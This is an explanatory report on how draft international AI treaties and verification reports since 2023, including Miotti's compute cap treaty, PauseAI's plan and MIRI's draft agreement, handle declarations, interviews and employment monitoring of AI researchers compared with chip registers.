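# How draft international AI agreements since 2023 treat the declaration of researchers and engineers

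## What is a personnel declaration, and which AI documents could contain one?

Arms control agreements often oblige states to declare possessions such as missiles, stocks of nuclear material and chemical plants. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published draft treaties that would extend this practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the time. Under these drafts, states would mainly declare chips and data centres. A treaty could also require a personnel declaration, which is a statement by a state to other states or an international body about the people working in a covered field, such as those who design and train AI systems. The declaration might name every researcher or give only the number of researchers.

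### What a declaration does

A state that has declared nothing can hide a laboratory without making a false statement. Once it has declared its laboratories, leaving one out makes the declaration false, and other states can treat that as a breach even if they never learn what work was done there.

Inspectors then look for errors and omissions. An error is an entry that does not match what it describes, such as when a state declares 5,000 chips in a building and inspectors count 8,000. An omission is a building missing from the declaration. Inspectors can find errors by visiting the declared sites, but to find omissions they need a lead from another source, such as a satellite image, an employee who talks, or the equipment supplier's sales records.

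Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process through which the members of an agreement can judge whether the others comply. They separate unilateral methods, which work without the other state's help, from cooperative ones. Arms controllers call a state's own satellites and other intelligence methods "national technical means" when it uses them to check compliance. In cooperative verification, a "Prover" tries to show that it is complying and a "Verifier" assesses the available evidence. Under some agreements each state plays both roles. A declaration is a cooperative act, but a Verifier with no independent evidence can do little with it beyond checking that the figures are consistent. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, similarly argues in its brief *Verification of Frontier AI* that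 AI developers' reports about themselves do not remove the need for outside checks.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement between the United States and China that would ban any training run above a set amount of computation unless the state declared it in advance and allowed monitoring. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive some of those records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and ask for managed access (a visit on terms that limit what the visitors see) if the evidence suggested a violation.

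The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a variant in which the developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would check that notice before granting access. This gives the Verifier a second record, held by somebody other than the developer. A personnel declaration has no obvious counterpart. Payrolls, tax files and visa records could be used to check a list of staff, but the declaring state or its companies hold nearly all of them.

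Every declaration leaves some doubt, and governments, rather than technical experts, decide how much is acceptable. Daley recalls the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismological findings. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

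### Three forms, and two other ways of reaching people

A state could account for its AI workforce with a named list, which identifies individuals, or an aggregate headcount, which gives the number of staff by site or category without naming them. A facility declaration covers sites, equipment or activities, but not individual staff. It is therefore not strictly a personnel declaration, but a drafter would weigh it as an alternative to the other two.

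Suppose a laboratory employs 400 people at two sites. The main office has 310 employees: 100 researchers, 90 engineers and 120 others. A data centre in another town has 20,000 AI chips and the other 90 employees: 20 researchers, 50 engineers and 20 others. The laboratory and the entries below are invented.

| Form | What the state would file |
|---|---|
| Named list | 400 entries of the type "full name, date of birth, employer, main office, researcher, training methods"; or 260 entries, if the agreement covers only researchers and engineers |
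| Aggregate headcount | Main office: 100 researchers, 90 engineers, 120 others. Data centre: 20 researchers, 50 engineers, 20 others |
| Facility declaration | Main office: address, floor area, "research on AI models". Data centre: address, electrical capacity, 20,000 chips, "model training". No entry on staff |

The gap between 400 and 260 comes from how personnel are defined, and any agreement on personnel would have to say whether to count contractors or doctoral students on six-month placements. Some of the 50 engineers at the data centre may look after the cooling plant and never work on a model. If the agreement left them out, the headcount would fall by a dozen or two even though nobody had quit. A named list has the same difficulty, though an inspector could go through it and ask what each person does.

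Anyone with the named list could get the headcount by adding up the entries, provided each one includes site and role. Neither document would reveal the 20,000 chips. The most useful form for an inspector depends on the violation she is looking for.

Two other provisions concern staff but are not declarations. One is an interview right, which allows inspectors to question staff with or without a prior list of them. At the data centre, an inspector could talk to whichever of the 90 were on shift. If she also had a named list, she could ask for a particular researcher, and ask where he was if he did not appear.

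Employment monitoring is continuing observation of where named or identifiable researchers work, whereas a list describes their employment on a single day. If a laboratory's state filed its list on 1 January and twelve researchers had left by June, monitoring would identify their next employers, which the January list could not do. States could approximate monitoring by exchanging new lists every few months. A foreign government could also attempt it without a declaration, using publications, conference programmes and professional profiles. A treaty text can therefore provide for interviews or monitoring without obliging any state to hand over a list.

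All of this information has uses besides checking compliance. Harack and colleagues call the problem the transparency-security tradeoff: the openness that a state needs to prove compliance may also make it less secure. Daley argues that even a narrow compliance report could help a rival work out a laboratory's development schedule if the rival combined it with data on hiring, publications, power consumption and supply chains. Rivals now have to piece the hiring data together themselves, but a detailed personnel declaration would hand it to them, certified by the state concerned. Daley's remedy is "filterability", a design in which the inspected party can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and in which the compliance claim can be separated from everything else. He concedes that it is still conjecture whether this can work for computing clusters against a hostile state.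 It looks harder for a list of names, because the declared information is itself the sensitive information.

### Why most proposals start from chips

Developers train frontier models on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic that such models require. The drafts count that arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as a multiplication. An inspector who knows the number of chips can therefore put a ceiling on the training. If each of the invented laboratory's 20,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and the laboratory gets 40 per cent of that in practice, then 90 days of training comes to

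20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A treaty can set a limit in that unit. Nobody has a comparable formula that starts from 120 researchers.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five technical reasons for starting with computing power: frontier AI requires it; large clusters are hard to hide; governments can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied; computing power is measurable; and few companies control the supply. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that chips are easier to place under verifiable control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Neither argument compares chips with people, but most of the reasoning also applies to that comparison. Researchers resemble chips in one respect, their scarcity, but they change jobs, work from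 home and take what they know with them.

Two of the board's four routes to verification depend on people: audits by human inspectors, and protections for whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly attest to what their employers claim. The other two are software records that are hard to falsify and mechanisms in the hardware. The board's list of things that could be verified includes computing capacity, protocols, data, location and the industry in which a system operates. It does not include the workforce, so staff would serve as witnesses under such a regime but would not be counted.

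The best argument for looking at personnel at all is that monitoring chips has weaknesses. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may sharply raise what a given amount of computing can achieve. Daley supports monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before the model is finished, but he denies that it is a permanent measure of capability. Some new abilities now come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which involves no new training run to declare. As the number of chips needed for a dangerous system falls, more of what a treaty has to control is the knowledge of the people who can build one.

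Verification hardware is not ready either. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for building verification into chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. The board suggests that a regime would have to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting.

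### The documents

A personnel declaration could appear in a treaty draft, which sets out what states would have to do, or in a verification report, which considers how one state could check on another but does not set obligations.

The first treaty proposal is a November 2023 paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil about a global cap on training compute. *A Narrow Path* followed in 2024 from a group around the campaign organisation ControlAI, and in 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, wrote two more. One (the book draft) is the annotated treaty published online with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other (the MIRI draft) is the example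 agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team released in November 2025.

Five of the documents are about verification. Akash Wasil and colleagues surveyed methods in 2024, and Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI catalogued mechanisms later that year. Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification in 2025. The other two are the Oxford-led report by Harack and colleagues and the UN board's brief.

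| Date | Document | Author | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty drafts and proposals** | | | |
| November 2023 | Treaty for a global compute cap | Miotti and Wasil | Private proposal |
| 2024 | *A Narrow Path* | Miotti and colleagues | Private proposal |
| 2025 | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Private proposal |
| 2025 | Book draft | Published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book | Private draft |
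| November 2025 | MIRI draft | MIRI Technical Governance Team | Private draft |
| **Verification reports** | | | |
| 2024 | Survey of verification methods | Wasil and colleagues | Research paper |
| 2024 | Catalogue of verification mechanisms | Scher and Thiergart | Research report |
| 2025 | Six layers of verification | Baker and colleagues | Research report |
| 2025 | *Verification for International AI Governance* | Harack and colleagues | Research report |
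| 2025 | *Verification of Frontier AI* | UN Scientific Advisory Board | Independent advice, not a UN position |

None of these documents binds a state.

### What governments have agreed

Official texts contain little that is comparable to the drafts. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence. It also does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of the work that a declaration of frontier researchers would cover therefore falls outside its scope.

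President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, so it is not an agreement between governments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to test them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not call for a declaration of staff or for the external auditor to be embedded in the company.

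The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same month. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for exchanging views on risks and benefits and for a channel to report incidents, but the quoted wording does not cover personnel. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit later that month, he reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentioned no published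 text from the dialogue itself.

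## Which other AI treaty drafts mention researchers at all?

The global compute cap treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the proposal by the campaign group PauseAI all mention people who develop AI, but none would require a list of their names or a total headcount. A state might report someone as a suspect, an employee might come forward as a whistleblower, or an auditor might interview staff. The declarations would cover chips, training runs and the use of computing power.

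### What states and companies would declare

The compute cap treaty is the most formal of the three. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets it out in numbered articles as a template for governments. The paper lists only Miotti as author, though later work also credits Akash Wasil. The treaty draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

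Under Article II, states would prohibit anyone, civilian or military, from developing, possessing or using an AI system above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold". Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, any entity developing or using a system would have to show that it follows safeguards such as third-party audits. The invented laboratory's 90-day training run in the previous section, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be 60 times the Moratorium Threshold.

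The declaration, in Article V, covers facilities. Each state would tell international authorities how much advanced AI hardware it has in "large concentrations", and where. The article does not set a date for the first report, an interval for updates or the number of chips that makes a concentration large. The invented laboratory's state would report the data centre and its 20,000 chips, but would not have to report the main office, where 310 of the 400 employees work.

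Article V also requires the reporting procedure to let inspectors verify hardware at declared facilities and detect secret ones, but it does not give them the means to do so. States would negotiate later about letting independent evaluators investigate on their territory and, under Article VI, about creating an international agency.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists provisions for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty but does not draft its articles. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise a compute threshold. These institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold during its development, at intervals the institutes approve. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

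Companies would do most of the reporting under this treaty. Cloud providers would tell "a designated authority" how much computing power each customer had used, and firms would report sales and purchases of AI hardware. The provisions list nothing that a state would file with other states. Inspectors could make routine visits, and a state that suspected another of a breach could request a challenge inspection. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they do not insist on one.

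PauseAI's plan (2024) would require developers to come forward earlier. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would approve new training runs above a certain size before they began, and would also approve deployments. PauseAI's example of a size limit is one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The plan does not specify what an application would contain, so the agency could ask who would do the work but would not be required to.

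PauseAI would also forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI (2025) revised the proposal in February 2025, replacing the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It did not change the agency's powers or the list of verification methods.

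### Where people appear

Article I of the compute cap treaty defines nine terms, but "researcher", "engineer" and "developer" are not among them. The only defined term that refers to a person is "whistleblower", which means any individual who reports unlawful or dangerous AI development to the state where it takes place or to a trusted international agency. Article VIII would require states to establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers but does not specify what these are.

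Article II comes closest to naming individuals. States would report to the United Nations Security Council any case in which "an individual or group is suspected" of developing or using highly dangerous AI, or of attempting to. Such a report could name a researcher, but it would be much narrower than a named list because researchers who kept to the rules would never appear in it. It also depends on the state noticing the person and being willing to report them, and a government running a secret programme would be very unlikely to report its own staff.

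Article VIII would require "civilian artificial intelligence developers" to share evidence of dangerous development and suspected breaches of the treaty. Miotti does not define "developers", so the word could mean companies or the engineers they employ. If it means engineers, one who suspected a colleague of starting a forbidden training run would have to report it. Under either reading, the duty would not apply to developers in military laboratories, although the ban itself covers military systems.

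Scholefield and colleagues come closest to proposing a right to interview employees. They describe how the IAEA assesses "safety culture" at nuclear facilities, meaning whether an organisation and its people treat safety as the overriding priority. IAEA visitors review documents and procedures and "interview staff" about their attitudes to safety and understanding of the risks. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require governance audits that check for a safety culture at AI developers, so an auditor who followed the IAEA's practice would question employees.

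However, the provision does not give auditors a right to do so, and accredited private firms could carry out the audits. An auditor asking whether engineers feel able to report a fault has a different job from an inspector checking whether they worked on an undeclared model. The same employees could answer both, but an employer might admit the auditor and refuse the inspector.

The paper also discusses know-your-customer checks, a practice from banking in which a company must establish who its customers are. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such checks for American cloud providers in 2023. According to Scholefield and colleagues, providers would report "information about a company, its personnel and intended use cases". The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also require these checks, but the only information it specifies is the amount of computing power customers use.

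If states adopted the fuller version, cloud providers would hold some information about a developer's staff that the developer does not control. An inspector could compare this information with a personnel declaration, which otherwise rests on records held by the declaring state and its companies. But "personnel" might mean only the few employees who manage the account, and a developer with its own data centre may have no outside provider.

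PauseAI's list of verification methods includes "incentivising whistleblowers" and "AI developer inspections". The list has a separate entry for data centre inspections, which suggests that developer inspections would take place where researchers work. PauseAI does not say what inspectors could ask there, or whether employees would have to answer.

None of these authors gives a reason for leaving out a staff list, but they do explain why they chose computing power. Scholefield and colleagues, like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, point out that computing power is detectable, measurable and possible to withhold. Miotti calls the compute thresholds a proxy for a model's capabilities. Both explanations concern what a treaty should limit, so a drafter could accept them and still ask for a headcount as a cross-check.

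### Joint laboratories and national rules

The compute cap treaty was modelled partly on Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Bilge's treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban anyone from developing them above 2.5 × 10^25. It would also set up an international commission alongside the laboratory.

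Such a laboratory would know its own staff because it employed them. Anyone elsewhere who trained a model in the range reserved for the laboratory would be in breach, whether or not they were on a list. States might therefore have less use for a declaration of researchers than under an agreement that let dozens of companies continue. The summary covers only Bilge's thresholds and institutions, so it does not show whether his articles mention staff.

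Two related proposals also focus on institutions. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* suggests four core components: compute thresholds, a shared laboratory for AI safety, access to safe models and a commission to monitor compliance. None of the four concerns staff. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) would confine very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory and coordinate licensing for higher-risk systems below that level. It also suggests an agency to set standards and monitor implementation.

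Governments could also regulate AI staff under national law without disclosing their identities to each other. *A Narrow Path*, the 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, begins with institutions, laws and policies that countries would adopt themselves to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase adds international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. The first phase could include national rules on researchers, but the outline of the phases does not show whether the plan contains any. *A Narrow Path* favours training compute over the number of parameters as a unit of control because compute is easier to monitor.

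Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, lists "personnel security" next to cybersecurity and physical security in the second phase of domestic regulation. Personnel security usually means vetting staff and limiting what they can access. A national regulator enforcing it would have reason to record the names of people with access to a model, but could do so without sharing them.

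Another 2023 draft, the *Treaty on the Moratorium of Large Scale AI Capabilities Research and Development*, mentions research in its title, which a compute cap would not need to do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses the fifteen articles of the institute's November 2025 draft and is not a new proposal.

### Why a compute cap can leave people out

Under a compute cap, a team breaks the rule only if it uses more than a certain amount of computation. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the previous section's example, and that these are operations of the kind the compute cap treaty counts. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would then take

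10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

A team with ten chips would need almost eight years, however talented its members were. If inspectors have accounted for every larger cluster and know what each one is doing, they can be confident that nobody has broken the cap, even if they don't know any researcher's name. They also don't need to track researchers who leave a declared laboratory, because a new employer would need chips of its own.

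The argument depends first on how much hardware states declare. At the same speed, 100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little under ten months, so a declaration limited to "large concentrations" would have to include clusters of about that size. Otherwise, a patient team could break the cap using undeclared chips. The lower limit in Miotti's treaty is much harder to police this way, because one chip could reach 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days and would not appear in a declaration of large concentrations. A state would have to find the people responsible by other means, such as licensing or a report from a colleague.

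Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. The hypothetical laboratory's 20,000 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about a day and a half, perhaps between two permitted jobs, and an accurate count of the chips would not reveal it. Records of the computation might, but Harack and colleagues' estimate of about five more years of work suggests that reliable ways of checking such records are not ready. Until they are, an engineer who saw the run could be the best witness available, so the whistleblower provisions are more important to these drafts than their short length implies.

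The link between computation and danger could also weaken, because it rests on an observed pattern that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether a threshold should also count the computation used to run a model and to improve it after its main training. Article II of Miotti's treaty separately prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they need, and chip declarations could not verify that ban for a system trained below the cap.

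The hardest condition to meet is probably lowering the cap as algorithms improve. Article III of Miotti's treaty acknowledges that dangerous systems will need less computation over time and provides for a review in Geneva at least once a year. If better methods halved the computation required each year, a system that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need 10^23 after a little over three years, and 100 chips could train it in a month. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months.

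Delegates could lower the compute cap in time only if they knew how quickly methods were improving. They could learn part of this from published research, but if a company kept a more efficient method secret, its researchers would know more than the delegates did. A cap can therefore depend on what researchers know even if it doesn't require their names. A list of names would not solve this problem by itself, because it would show who worked at the company but not what they had discovered. Delegates might learn that from interviews or whistleblowers, if employees were willing and legally free to talk.

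PauseAI expects the problem to get worse as training gets cheaper. Its 2024 text put the cost of training a model the size of GPT-3 at millions of dollars, and warned that potentially superintelligent models might one day cost a few thousand dollars or less to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. It suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving computing hardware. The publication limits would restrict individual researchers even if no government ever asked for their names. *Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty, the book draft, goes further and treats improvements in frontier training methods and research into decentralised training as Restricted Research.

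A compute cap without a staff list is therefore most convincing for large training runs in the first years after an agreement, provided states declare almost all their chips and inspectors can check how the chips are used.

The table compares the three proposals. It leaves out Bilge's treaty and *A Narrow Path*, because a summary is not enough to show that a provision is absent.

| Draft | Named list | Aggregate headcount | Facility declaration | Interview right | Duties on individuals |
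|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty (Miotti) | No | No | Yes: states report the amount and locations of large concentrations of AI hardware | None stated; states would negotiate access for independent evaluators | Civilian "developers" must report dangers and suspected breaches, if the term includes individuals |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | No | No | None by states; cloud providers report customers' compute use, and firms report hardware sales and purchases | None stated; governance audits might include interviews | None stated |
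| PauseAI's proposal | No | No | None stated; developers need approval for training runs above a certain size and for deployments | None stated; the plan includes inspections of AI developers | Possible limits on publishing training algorithms |

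## Does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft require a list of researchers?

No article of the MIRI draft would require a state to hand over a list of its AI researchers. The draft would require a register of chips, with serial numbers where available, and would allow an international body to track where certain researchers work. This would be hard to do without knowing who they are, so someone would probably compile a list, though no state would have to declare it.

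*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft's articles with notes on each. Like Miotti's treaty, the draft would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict research, which gives inspectors a reason to look at people as well as machines.

### Why the draft restricts research as well as training

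Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap because they reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Citing a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, Scher and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year.

This matters for the chips that the draft would leave unmonitored. Owners could keep sets of up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside declared facilities. By the authors' estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. Few people would cheat if it took two years. But if algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, the time needed to match today's 10^24 FLOP model would be

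730 days ÷ 3^n after n years,

which is eight months after one year, 81 days after two and 27 days after three.

States could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips. To keep the wait at two years, they would have to cut it from 16 H100s to about five, then two, then less than one, and in the fourth year to a fifth of an H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the rule would cover some home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

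Progress may also come in jumps, which would give governments less warning than steady improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The paper also raises the concern that methods other than deep learning might need far less computation.

The calculation assumes that the historical trend would continue under the agreement. Researchers who could no longer run large experiments might improve their algorithms more slowly, so a cap alone might remain effective for longer than these figures suggest. But halving the rate of improvement would delay the problem by only a few years, and the draft is meant to support a halt that could last for decades.

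### What counts as Restricted Research

Article VIII would restrict better methods for training general-purpose AI if they significantly raised capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required. It would also restrict decentralised training that escaped monitoring, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

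The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which would coordinate verification, would have a Research Controls division to classify restricted work as Banned or Controlled. States would have to prevent Banned Research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Controlled Research could continue, but states would have to monitor it and let the division review it.

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* covers more research than the MIRI draft. It would restrict any improvement to frontier methods that made AI more capable or made its "development, deployment, or use" more efficient. It also lists research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning as a separate category, whereas the MIRI draft covers such research only if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. If an engineer found a way to run a finished model more efficiently on phones, the book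 draft could well restrict her work. The MIRI article probably would not, although its notes describe the ban more broadly, as covering research that advances "AI capabilities or performance".

The verification provisions in Article IX apply to researchers who have worked on restricted topics and to those now working in "adjacent areas". At the invented laboratory, the 120 researchers would be covered if they had worked on frontier training methods, even though that work was legal at the time. The engineers who look after the cooling plant would not be covered, and whether the other engineers would be depends on what counts as adjacent. According to the notes, states would decide that for themselves, so two states could apply the article to quite different groups.

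### Article IX, clause by clause

The first paragraph would have a domestic agency in each state "maintain awareness of and relationships with" researchers and organisations in adjacent areas, so that it could tell them which research is restricted. The agency would need contact details for the people it dealt with, but the clause does not require it to register everyone. It could do much of this work through employers.

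The agency would also impose penalties and provide a secure way to report restricted discoveries that researchers make by accident. It would share those reports with the Research Controls division. Under the first paragraph, the agency would send no other information abroad. The draft does not specify whether the reports would name the discoverer.

Under the second paragraph, on international verification, the Research Controls division "will develop and implement verification mechanisms", which "could include but are not limited to" interviews, employment monitoring and embedded auditors. The division would therefore have to set up some form of verification, but it could leave out all three of these.

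The same wording would let the division add a named list later. The CTB could change how it implements Article IX without amending the agreement, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. States would then have to assist with the mechanisms it adopted. A third country might object that a duty to declare its researchers is a fundamental revision, which requires an amendment. The objection would not help that country much, because amendments also require only the consent of the Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China.

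American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the division would coordinate them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) gives an example in which a former AI company employee says that their start-up now builds a permitted product, and the inspector tries to find out whether this is true.

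The researcher's home state could oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". An observer might stop a foreign official from seeking trade secrets or trying to recruit the researcher. But a researcher who knows about a secret government project is unlikely to mention it in front of that government's observer.

An appendix to the draft also proposes using interviews to find undeclared chips. Interviewees could include data-centre operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who install heating and cooling. An engineer from the invented data centre's cooling plant could therefore face questions about chips, even though Article IX would not apply to him. Scher and colleagues rate such interviews as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 100 H100s or more, but only somewhat useful for international verification, where inspectors would mainly use them for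 spot checks.

The employment clause provides for monitoring the employment status of the same two groups, people who previously worked on restricted topics and people who now work in adjacent areas. It does not specify who would do the monitoring, whereas the clauses on interviews and auditors both assign the work to the United States and China.

The embedded auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories or projects that are hard to tell apart from Restricted Research. Scher imagines OpenAI promising to stop frontier training and work only on products, with auditors inside the company to check. An auditor at the invented laboratory's main office would soon know many of its 310 staff without a list, but she would learn much less about the people who had left.

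Finally, the findings would go into reports for the Executive Council. The reports would keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible" to protect individuals and states.

In the talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's "big question marks" and described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach". According to the published notes, intelligence services would probably notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware could be much harder to find. Inspectors would then have no large cluster to look for, so information about the researchers would matter more.

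### What changed from the book draft

Article IX of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same structure and much of the same wording, but differs mainly in who would check on researchers and how closely. The book's draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, relies on a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The agency's 15-member Executive Council would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states.

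| Provision | Book draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | ISIA conducts them | The United States and China conduct them; the home state may oversee |
| Employment monitoring | Employment status and whereabouts | Employment status |
| Embedded auditors | From the ISIA | From the United States and China |
| Recipients of the reports | Executive Council of 15 states | Executive Council, at first the United States and China |

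Scher and colleagues gave the two powers a larger role because they believe that both would insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that parallel efforts would reassure each of them with the least loss of autonomy. The arrangement would also not disrupt their existing intelligence work.

The change means that officials of a foreign government, rather than of an international agency, would interview researchers. American and Chinese officials could both interview a Canadian researcher, but Canada would have no seat on the council that received the findings unless the United States and China agreed to admit it.

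The notes give no reason for dropping "whereabouts". The deletion fits the paper's statement elsewhere that verification should use "non-invasive measures", since following people's movements might require travel records or location data. But monitoring employment alone would mostly catch people whose declared jobs were suspicious. If a government gave the staff of a secret project cover jobs at a university, their employment status would look innocent, while their whereabouts might show that they spent every week at a military base.

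The later versions keep the MIRI draft's approach. The 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, repeats the argument about algorithms and refers readers to the full report for the articles. MIRI's 2026 summary outlines Article IX without mentioning a list of researchers.

### The register of chips

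Article V is much more demanding about hardware. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, and states would have to bring all such clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. By the same deadline, each state would have to submit a register to the CTB with the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and then update it at least every 90 days.

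States would also have to give the CTB at least 14 days' notice before transferring chips, even within the country, and get its approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the CTB had arranged for its destruction to be certified.

The invented laboratory's chips are each about as fast as an H100, so its state would register all 20,000 of them, but would not have to register any of the 120 researchers. The CTB would know two weeks in advance if the laboratory sent a single server to another city, but nobody would have to tell the CTB if the laboratory's best researcher left for a start-up.

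Some of this difference follows from how inspectors can check the two kinds of record. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to compare chip declarations with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records, and to visit the buildings that house the chips. It is also clear which state should register a chip, because a chip is in one place at a time. The notes on Article VIII describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips remotely in a third. The draft would make each state responsible for its own part in this. The third state would register the chips, but a register of people would need a further rule to decide which state should list the employee.

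The draft compares monitoring individuals with monitoring organisations only for the semiconductor industry. It suggests that states could extend monitoring to the engineers who design and make chips, but that monitoring the companies might be cheaper, since a small group of engineers would struggle to build a chip factory alone. This reasoning applies less well to AI algorithms, because a small group with a new idea and a modest number of chips is one of the threats the research restrictions are supposed to address.

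The draft also has a way to detect forbidden research without monitoring researchers. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code before the run began. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted work. This check would catch only people who tried to use their discovery in a declared run.

### Would employment monitoring need a list?

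To monitor someone's employment status over time, an observer has to recognise the same person at two dates. Suppose a laboratory with 120 researchers gives up frontier training and twelve of them leave by June. From headcounts, the observer would learn that 108 remain. The observer might also learn that nearby universities hired ten AI researchers in the same months, but not whether these were the same people or where the other two went. To find that out, the observer would need the twelve names and some record of each person's new employer.

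A state could try to avoid sharing names by giving each researcher a code number. Foreign monitors would then see that number 87 had moved from a laboratory to a university. The list would still exist, but only the state would know which researcher each number referred to. The monitors could not check the entry without identifying number 87, so they would have to rely on the state's word, which the monitoring is meant to check.

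American officials who wanted to interview former frontier researchers in China would similarly need to know whom to ask for. If China chose the interviewees, it could leave out anyone who worked on a secret project.

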